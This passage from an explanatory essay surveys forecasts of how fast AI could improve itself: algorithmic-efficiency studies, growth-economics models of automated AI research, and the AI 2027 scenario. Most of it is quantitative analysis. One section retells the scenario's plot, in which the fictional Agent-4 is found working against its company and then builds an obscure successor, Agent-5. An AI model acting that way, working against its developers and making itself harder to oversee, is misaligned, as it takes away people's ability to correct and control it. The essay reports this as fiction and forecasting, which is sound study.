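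This left most of the 22,000 unexplained. The team next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see whether the difference grew. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest target score, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Transformers with and without the refinements made since 2017, however, improved at nearly the same rate as their size increased. The team extended these trends to a typical large training run of 2023 and added a correction for the balance between model size and training text. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text until DeepMind published the better "Chinchilla" recipe in 2022.

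| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Equivalent doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |

The three gains multiply to roughly 3,360. Two changes therefore account for 88 percent of the doublings that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and a factor of 6.5 separates their total from the earlier estimate. They describe progress as punctuated, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about 20 percent of nine years of progress, though they warned that this could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more computing power. (Gundlach's team cites the same work for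 a 60-fold gain.)

A couple of ideas produced most of the progress in these results, which seems to favour Yudkowsky, but the gains depended on computing power, so the results don't support a takeoff at the speed of thought. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and kept growing as companies spent more. In a training run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards, the whole decade's progress may have amounted to only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period. A seed AI that invented the transformer on a small computer would have gained far less from it than a company with a data centre, and might not have realised how good the idea was.

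DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, is a more recent example. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits new algorithms with much of its strong performance on limited hardware, but notes that the model's most important innovations work best at large scale. An AI company with plenty of chips can use such an idea soon after finding it. But it must first test the idea at that scale, and the computing power this takes can determine how fast the loop runs.

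The dependence on scale also complicates forecasts. If companies had switched to transformers and then invented nothing else, measurements against the LSTM would still have shown algorithms improving every year as training runs grew. Gundlach's team calculates that the same series of models could show 63 percent annual progress against the LSTM and none against an ordinary transformer. They infer that algorithmic progress could slow substantially if computing power stopped growing, which would count against a software intelligence explosion. Forethought is more cautious. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the finding weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress. Forethought thinks the finding could support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

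The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its models had fewer than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns, and its trend lines start at about a millionth of the computation used in the 2023 runs. The two large changes kept a majority share when the team varied the difference between the trend lines by 25 percent either way, but much better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. The team ran no experiments on training data and left out newer methods such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the results cover only part of what makes a current model capable.

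The shares also don't measure how much work it took to find each idea. The transformer may have needed only a small team at the end, but that team built on years of other people's experiments, including many that failed. AI researchers might find the next idea of that size in a week or have to search through thousands of bad ones first, and we can't tell which from a list of successful ideas.

### Byrnes and a different kind of AI

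Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the main current case for a very fast rise that starts from an insight. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, though he doesn't argue for this in the post. He thinks researchers will eventually discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" like the one in the human brain. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. People learned to farm, do science and build rockets with the same brain design.

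Byrnes estimates that going from an AI system that seems irrelevant to one that is superintelligent would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He puts the calendar time at zero to two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points within about a week. He says that closing the same gap in ability takes millions of person-years of work in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate research.

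These figures depend on training taking little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI, using a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest language models of 2022. He thinks ten or so data-centre chips could train one from scratch to adult human ability in perhaps a couple of weeks. If so, neither large experiments nor long training runs would delay the process for long.

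Byrnes's case for a short takeoff, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't depend on the AI improving itself. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, he expects recalcitrance to be low once researchers have the right idea, so ordinary human effort would be enough. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short period. He also thinks most of the difficulty comes before takeoff begins. Few people would take a new kind of AI seriously until it did things that language models can't, and he thinks it would be almost finished by then. He expects it to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", so the short takeoff could follow decades of slow research.

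Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the first version of a new method would probably be inefficient. Somebody would run it on a huge cluster, perhaps combined with language models, and it could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also doubted that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, he wrote, but developing that core took many years of research.

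They also disagree about what Go shows. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned from self-play and took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that going far beyond that level needed 30 to 300 times as much computation, and he expects a general AI to gain less from each tenfold increase when it is near the level of top human experts. A 300-fold increase is easy for a program that runs on one graphics card, but much harder for one that already fills a data centre.

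Another reader argued from evolution that the brain can't depend on one all-or-nothing trick. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so the brain's algorithm might combine something like 20 innovations, each useful and hard to discover. Byrnes answered that the first few innovations might not add up to anything impressive by the standards of AI research, so outsiders would still see a jump. A third reader compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece. Inventors developed the engine through cruder working machines, but a copy may do nothing until the last part is in place.

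In 2026 Byrnes used the study by Gundlach's team to support his side. His post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018. He thinks this shows that researchers got close to the method's limit fairly quickly, and that a brain-like method could mature quickly too. He calls this weak evidence, and says he wrote the post fast and is not an expert on the subject.

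One of Byrnes's own examples suggests that much of the progress in AI comes from things other than learning algorithms. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2, an early language model. Andrej Karpathy's small program nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, fitting the software to the machines for 2.5, and better data for 8. If he is right, choosing better training data helped most, which is closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's. Byrnes replies that a brain-like AI would not depend on training data in this way, but nobody can check that until one exists.

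Greenblatt expects a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade, though he says the answer depends on what one counts. His range and Byrnes's overlap between six months and two years. But Byrnes measures from a point when the new method still looks like a niche research topic, while Greenblatt expects AI to be doing much of the research before the final rise begins.

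## Growth models of automated research, and why they give months to years

Nobody can predict whether the next large gain in AI will come from one insight or hundreds of small ones. Economists who study innovation usually avoid this problem by averaging over past discoveries. They compare how much research a field did with how much its technology improved, and assume the relationship will continue. Many recent forecasts of automated AI research take the same approach, with AI systems in place of human researchers.

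### The equation

The usual starting point is a formula from growth economics called the Jones model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. For now, A can stand for the number of AI workers a fixed stock of chips can run.

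The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work or have to wait for somebody else's result.

The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Ideas seem to get harder to find in most fields. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

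Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation it grows with the software itself. If an improvement halves the computation that each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

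growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get shorter if r is above 1, get longer if r is below 1, and all take the same time if r is exactly 1.

We can also use the equation to estimate r with data from a period when humans did all the work. When effort and software both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of software. So r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

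### From all of AI progress to software alone

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, published an influential model of this kind in 2023. It is known as the compute-centric model because it treats effective compute as what makes AI more capable. In the model, spending on chips grows and AI gradually takes over the work of improving chips and algorithms. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

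That estimate covers a period when AI has automated only part of the work. Davidson's later models mostly start when AI can do all AI research, and they assume a fixed stock of chips, so their shorter forecasts don't necessarily contradict the estimate.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the later approach with an invented example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

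If each doubling instead takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the first still lasts two months, but the second lasts a month and a half and the third about five weeks. These times add up to less than eight months, however many doublings there are. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1. An r of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence, though Eth and Davidson suggest that governments could hold progress near it by adding restrictions when it sped up and lifting them when it slowed, much as many used lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

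They also calculate what happens if the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They compare this very roughly to the present yearly gain from software and hardware together. With r at 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fifth less than five. The whole series adds up to about 81 days.

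So r matters a great deal after a year or so, but progress is fast at first even in the version where it later slows down. A government that hoped to pause AI by freezing the supply of chips could still see about a year's worth of progress at today's rate, and that progress would come from systems that could already do the work of AI researchers.

### Estimating the returns

Eth and Davidson take their main estimate of r from Epoch AI's work on image recognition systems. The efficiency of training these systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers grew more slowly. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs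 that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

These figures leave out gains from fine-tuning and from giving models better tools, and they only partly count new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could roughly double r, which gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the evidence comes from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. The threshold of 1 is the midpoint of that range on a log scale, so their argument makes accelerating progress plausible but not much more likely than not.

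Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made new estimates of r for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling as a stand-in for research effort, and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. The central values of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. Language modelling had the highest, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below 1.

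A count of language papers leaves out relevant work from other fields. Residual connections, for example, are a standard part of the transformer but came largely from computer vision. The count also gives equal weight to a paper that took a weekend and one that needed a large cluster for months.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's records from late 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. From OpenAI's budget they guessed that computing made up about two-thirds of research input. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in inputs gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But OpenAI also drew on academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so including them would lower the overall growth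 in inputs and raise r.

Both methods rely on data from a period when computing power grew rapidly. If software improved partly because researchers had more and more chips to experiment with, r would be lower once the supply stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that in a simple version of the model where chips provide two-thirds of research input, all their estimates of r fall by a factor of three, to below 1. The findings of Gundlach's team on the transformer also suggest that r would be lower.

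The output data behind the estimates are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software in each field, so they had to assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up. They conclude that more statistical analysis of existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. For example, an AI company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how much each researcher discovers.

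In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to correct for several of these problems by adjusting Epoch's figure for computer vision step by step.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Cheaper training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
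| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, tools and other gains after the main training | 4 |
| Multiply by 0.75 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Researchers have used up many easy gains by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final r is close to the initial estimate only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The factor of 2 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and changing nothing else lowers the final r to about 1.02. Forethought therefore uses a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance of acceleration at about 60 percent.

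### More researchers or better ones

The step from A to E is easiest to defend when A measures how efficiently an AI runs. But nearly all estimates of r use training efficiency, and companies often use gains in training efficiency to build a more capable model rather than to run more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, and call this assumption potentially questionable.

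*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes the objection further by pointing out that a model that treats extra copies as equal to extra ability implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper proposes separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

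This could move the forecasts in either direction. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, a gain in ability adds more to research effort than the simple equation allows, and r should be higher. But Ho and Whitfill note that if A measured intelligence, it would plausibly have grown much more slowly than effective compute over the past decade, and r would be lower.

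### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, Eth, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, use Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. They average the estimates for the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last (2^(−0.39)). They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double the efficiency of training.

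| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since full automation | Software compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32 times |
| 7th | 26 days | 16 months | 128 times |
| 9th | 15 days | 17 months | 512 times |

During the ninth doubling, the growth rate passes ten times its starting value. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If software had kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would have improved only about 14-fold over the same 17 months.

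If the series continues without end, it adds up to

4.5 / (1 − 0.76) = about 19 months

After 19 months, the equation gives infinitely good software. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before that point, so progress is ten times as fast as at the start when a tenth of the 19 months is left, and a hundred times as fast when a hundredth is left, which is less than six days.

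The equation must therefore stop holding at some point in the last two months, if not before. The 20th doubling would take about 18 hours and the 30th about an hour, but some research problems have to be solved one after another, and chips have a limited speed. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the table. The 17-month figure is more believable than the 19-month one because it requires only nine doublings, but the last few take less than a month each.

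Even if the equation holds for those nine doublings, the timing depends on more than r. The average λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. But the ratio only determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, progress would take about three years to reach the tenfold pace. It would take six with a λ of 0.3, the value Davidson and Houlden use after allowing for the part of research that depends on computing power.

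The calculation also assumes that progress starts at today's pace, so replacing every human researcher with AI makes no immediate difference. That starting pace is probably too slow, since a company could run far more AI researchers than it now has staff. If full automation immediately made software progress ten times as fast, every entry in the table would shrink to a tenth. The nine doublings would take 1.7 months instead of 17, and progress by the end would be a hundred times as fast as today. Raising r from 1.39 to 3, with λ unchanged, would shorten the 17 months only to about eight and a half. The starting pace therefore deserves at least as much attention as r, although most of the published argument has been about r.

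### Adding a head start and a ceiling

Forethought's model includes both the starting pace and a limit on how good software can become. Davidson and Houlden gave each input a range of values, drew from the ranges at random, and ran the model many times.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
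| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel work (λ, reduced for reliance on computing power) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is how many times faster AI software would improve if AI companies replaced each researcher with 30 equally skilled AIs that think 30 times as fast. The evidence for its size is mostly expert opinion. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports estimates for this scenario from five researchers at leading AI companies. When asked directly about AI progress as a whole, they gave speed-ups from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this mean to 10 for software alone. When the researchers estimated the sources of the gain separately, the figure for software came to 28. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower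 median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

They estimate the ceiling by comparing AI with human learning. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28 arithmetic operations, and that a human brain performs about 10^24 while a person grows up and learns. This leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, give or take a factor of a hundred. They think software could eventually become 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficient as the brain, partly because the brain learns from so little data. It has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than current recipes would recommend for a model of that size. Better teaching material and freedom from the brain's physical constraints could also help. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year,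 so they count each factor of ten as a year of progress.

The researchers say that much of this is guesswork. Epoch found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved a hundredfold in three years, and found no gain much larger than that over any period. The simulation's ceiling is between a million and ten million billion times better than the starting point.

Under the model's assumptions, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling and reaches zero there. In a run with median values, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Software progress accelerates slightly at first, with each doubling taking about 97 percent as long as the last, and then slows down.

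The simulation gives a 57 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and an 18 percent chance of more than ten years. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are 41 and 12 percent. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, from software and computing power together. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to 60 and 20 percent and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless somebody discovers a radically different kind of AI.

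Feedback has surprisingly little effect on the one-year results. The model assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so a median run, with an initial eightfold speed-up in software, would make four years of progress in its first year at a constant pace, even with no new chips. Three years of progress would require a sixfold speed-up, and ten years would require a 20-fold speed-up. Given the range in the table, the initial speed-up has a 60 percent chance of exceeding sixfold and a 17 percent chance of exceeding 20-fold. The full simulation gives almost the same chances of three and ten years of progress, because runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down or reach the ceiling.

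Feedback makes a bigger difference over four months. Without it, the chance of three years of progress in that time would be about 21 percent instead of 41 percent, and the chance of ten years would be zero. The researchers' guesses about the initial speed-up are enough to support expecting a year of very fast progress, but a much sharper burst depends on r staying well above 1.

Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the model. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain AI hardly altered the results. Letting AI speed up research gradually over the five years before full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32 percent. The chance rose, even though gradual automation should use up easy gains early, because the simulation then starts at an earlier date, when r is higher and the ceiling is further away, and counts the progress made on the way to full automation.

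These models give months to years, rather than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky expected, because in most runs the doubling time starts at weeks and shrinks slowly. It starts at weeks because it is a measured doubling time of a few months divided by a moderate speed-up, and it shrinks slowly because r is close to 1. Shorter times are possible under the same equation: with the highest values in the table and no ceiling, the first doubling would take about three days and the whole infinite series would take 11 days. But such runs are rare, because they need an extreme value for every input.

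The measured doubling time is uncertain. Eth and Davidson use six months for software efficiency, and Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months. Forethought uses three, because it counts a gain in ability as worth more than the same gain in the number of copies. This choice alone can halve or double a forecast. The equation also has no term for generation time. It assumes continuous improvement in software, so it can't show whether a company could build and test a new model in the few days that the fastest runs allow.

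### Loops that include chips and money

In practice, companies would keep buying chips once AI could do their research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one industry makes research in others more productive. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips let AI companies run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further.

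Linked software and hardware loops can accelerate growth even when neither would do so alone. Suppose that research effort is proportional to software quality multiplied by the amount of hardware, and that AI does the research on both. Software and hardware each have their own r, the percentage by which they eventually grow when research effort grows by 1 percent. Together they raise effort by the sum of these percentages, so growth accelerates when the two values of r add up to more than 1. If r is 0.7 for software, for example, it only has to be more than 0.3 for hardware.

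Historical estimates for hardware are far higher. Eth and Davidson quote about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they suspect both are somewhat too high. Those figures also measure research by spending, which includes laboratories and equipment as well as people, so AI workers alone might not produce the same returns.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't change this result, as long as automation advances fast enough. As in the 17-month example, infinite growth is physically impossible, and the six-year figure comes from a simplified economy and isn't a forecast. The result does show how growth could run away even when the returns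 to software research alone are too low to cause it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also allows for loops of this kind, in which higher output pays for more computing power and data and so may relieve shortages of either. It reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for ability that becomes infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term for any dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. A burst of progress that runs into a ceiling therefore counts only under their definition.

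Because chip factories take years to build, the extra feedback loops make eventual acceleration more likely but do little to speed up progress in the first year. If the returns to software research are below 1, progress could jump when AI takes over the research, slow down for a few years, and then speed up again as the new factories open.

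## From automated coding to superintelligence in AI 2027 and its revisions

The growth models treat AI software as one quantity that improves smoothly, so they give little idea of what AI could do at each stage. AI 2027, a scenario that a team of forecasters published in April 2025, assigns dates to specific levels of ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and Eli Lifland did much of the forecasting behind it. In the scenario, AI can automate all coding in March 2027 and far surpasses people at every mental task by December.

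### Nine months at OpenBrain

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI. This research speed-up applies only to algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.

By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. It is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but about three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists have better research taste. Research taste includes choosing a research direction, picking experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

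In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help find the two methods behind Agent-3. One lets the model think in long lists of numbers instead of words. The other is a training loop similar to the one AlphaGo used to learn Go. OpenBrain gives the model extra time, tools or copies of itself so that it produces better answers than it normally would, and trains it to reach those answers directly. It then repeats the process with the improved model.

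| Date | Milestone | Research speed-up | Copies and their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly level with the best engineers | 3 times | Thousands |
| March | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times | 200,000, equal to 50,000 of the best coders at 30 times human speed |
| June | Agent-3 after more training | 10 times | 250,000 |
| August | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | |
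| September | Agent-4 | 50 times | 300,000 at 50 times human speed |
| October | Agent-4 designs its successor | | 300,000 at 60 times human speed |
| November | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | |
| December | Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | |

The last two speed-ups come from a forecast that accompanied the scenario. That forecast also puts the March figure at 5 instead of 4.

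In AI 2027, Agent-3 does as much coding in March as 1.5 million of the best human coders, but algorithms improve only four times as fast because research involves other time-consuming work besides coding. By June, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Overall AI progress is only about five times as fast, since the company's computing power still grows at the usual rate. Without people, research at this stage would be half as fast.

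Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, even when running at human speed. The copies do about a year of thinking every week, and algorithms improve at about the same rate. In October, after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, a committee votes on whether to keep using it. The scenario has a different ending for each decision, and the dates in the table come from the ending where the committee keeps using Agent-4.

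In November Agent-4 works out how its own network produces its thoughts. It then builds Agent-5, rewriting much of the network as program code that is readable but very long and obscure. This is the closest the scenario comes to a seed AI. But Yudkowsky's program edits its own code from the beginning, while OpenBrain's AI can do so only after eight months of research by hundreds of thousands of copies.

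A very high research speed-up might not last. If human researchers would run out of possible improvements after five to ten years, AI that works 100 times as fast would run out after 18 to 37 days.

Most of the AI 2027 team expected events to move more slowly than the scenario describes. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for readability, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of plausible futures would be slower.

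### Human years divided by a speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the pace in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that OpenBrain's computing power for training does not increase afterwards. For each gap between milestones, they estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without help from AI, then divide that time by the research speed-up from AI.

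In AI 2027, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the best researcher's lead over the median one. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every mental task.

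| Gap | Years for humans alone (80 percent interval) | Speed-up at start and end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15 percent chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

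The medians in the second column add up to 118 years of human research. With AI doing the work, the median forecast for getting from automated coding to superintelligence is about a year, which puts superintelligence in April 2028. The 80 percent interval for that date runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The first gap shows how the division works. At a constant speed-up of 5, four years of human research would take 0.8 years, and at a constant 25 they would take 0.16 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the speed-up grow exponentially from one value to the other as the research gets done. If H is the number of human years and the speed-up rises from a to b, the time is

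(H / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

With an H of 4, an a of 5 and a b of 25, the formula gives 0.40 years, or a little under five months, so the average speed-up is about 10. Including the 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher lowers the median to roughly the 0.3 years in the table. The formula also reproduces the medians for the other two gaps.

The answer depends most on H, the number of human years. Raising H from 1.5 to 10 lengthens the time for the first gap from under two months to a year. Raising the first speed-up from 3.4 to 10, the range Kokotajlo and Lifland give, shortens that time only from six months to three. Raising the second from 8 to 139, also their range, shortens it from about eight months to three. Their simulation leaves out uncertainty about the speed-ups, so nearly all the spread in their results comes from H.

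They have little to base H on. For the first gap, they consider what a superhuman coder might lack. If it needs only new training tasks, they guess that closing the gap would take two years of human work. If those tasks also need much more computing power, or if the gap is a scientific problem, they guess about five years. Their main precedent is the many apparent barriers that researchers have overcome in the past decade. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland called these estimates the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask the question.

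The estimate for the second gap is even more sensitive to its assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that OpenBrain needs ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, to build an AI as good as its median researcher, and five more to match its best. Those five years increase total research by half, from 10 years to 15. The second gap is twice as large, so the total must grow by half twice more, to about 34 years, or 19 more. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 more years instead of 19. With AI doing the work, the gap would then take 11 months instead of three and a half.

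The speed-ups have somewhat better support. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast as the company does now, but experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to interpret them. They estimate how much the extra coding labour could help by catching bugs, shrinking experiments and letting the most urgent project use all the chips at once. Their guesses multiply to a speed-up of 5.8, and they settle on 5.

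A similar list for the superhuman AI researcher gives a speedup of 417 times, which they reject as too high in favor of two other estimates. The first starts with workers who are 30 times as fast but have no extra computing power, which they think would speed up progress sevenfold. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the company's best multiplies it by another 2.5. They then cut the result roughly in half because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which leaves 26. The second estimate starts from the answers of five AI company researchers and comes to 24. Forethought also used the average of those answers.

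The two results agree closely, but both include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The 417 also casts doubt on the 5, since Kokotajlo and Lifland obtained both in much the same way, and they acknowledge that this is a reason for a lower estimate. They extrapolate to get the later speed-ups. In the same survey, the median answer was that research is 3.25 times as productive with the best researchers' taste as with the median researchers' taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, so they multiply 25 by about 10 to get 250, and then by another 8 for superintelligence.

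Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted, expected a slower rise. Their combined median was about half a year for the first gap and a year for the second.

### Objections to the takeoff forecast

One common objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that if part of a process stays slow, that part limits how much the whole can speed up. If some task takes 10 percent of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this counts how quickly researchers work and ignores how much they learn. Even if half of their time goes into building experiments and AI doesn't shorten that time, progress could more than double if AI chose much better experiments.

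This answers the strict version of the objection well, but it makes the whole forecast depend on how much research taste can improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at choosing experiments. They argue that differences between researchers show no sign of shrinking near the top, and that humans are unlikely to be close to the limits of intelligence. Neither point establishes how quickly an AI could gain the extra taste, and a ratio of about 3 between good and excellent researchers is weak evidence for a factor of 1,000.

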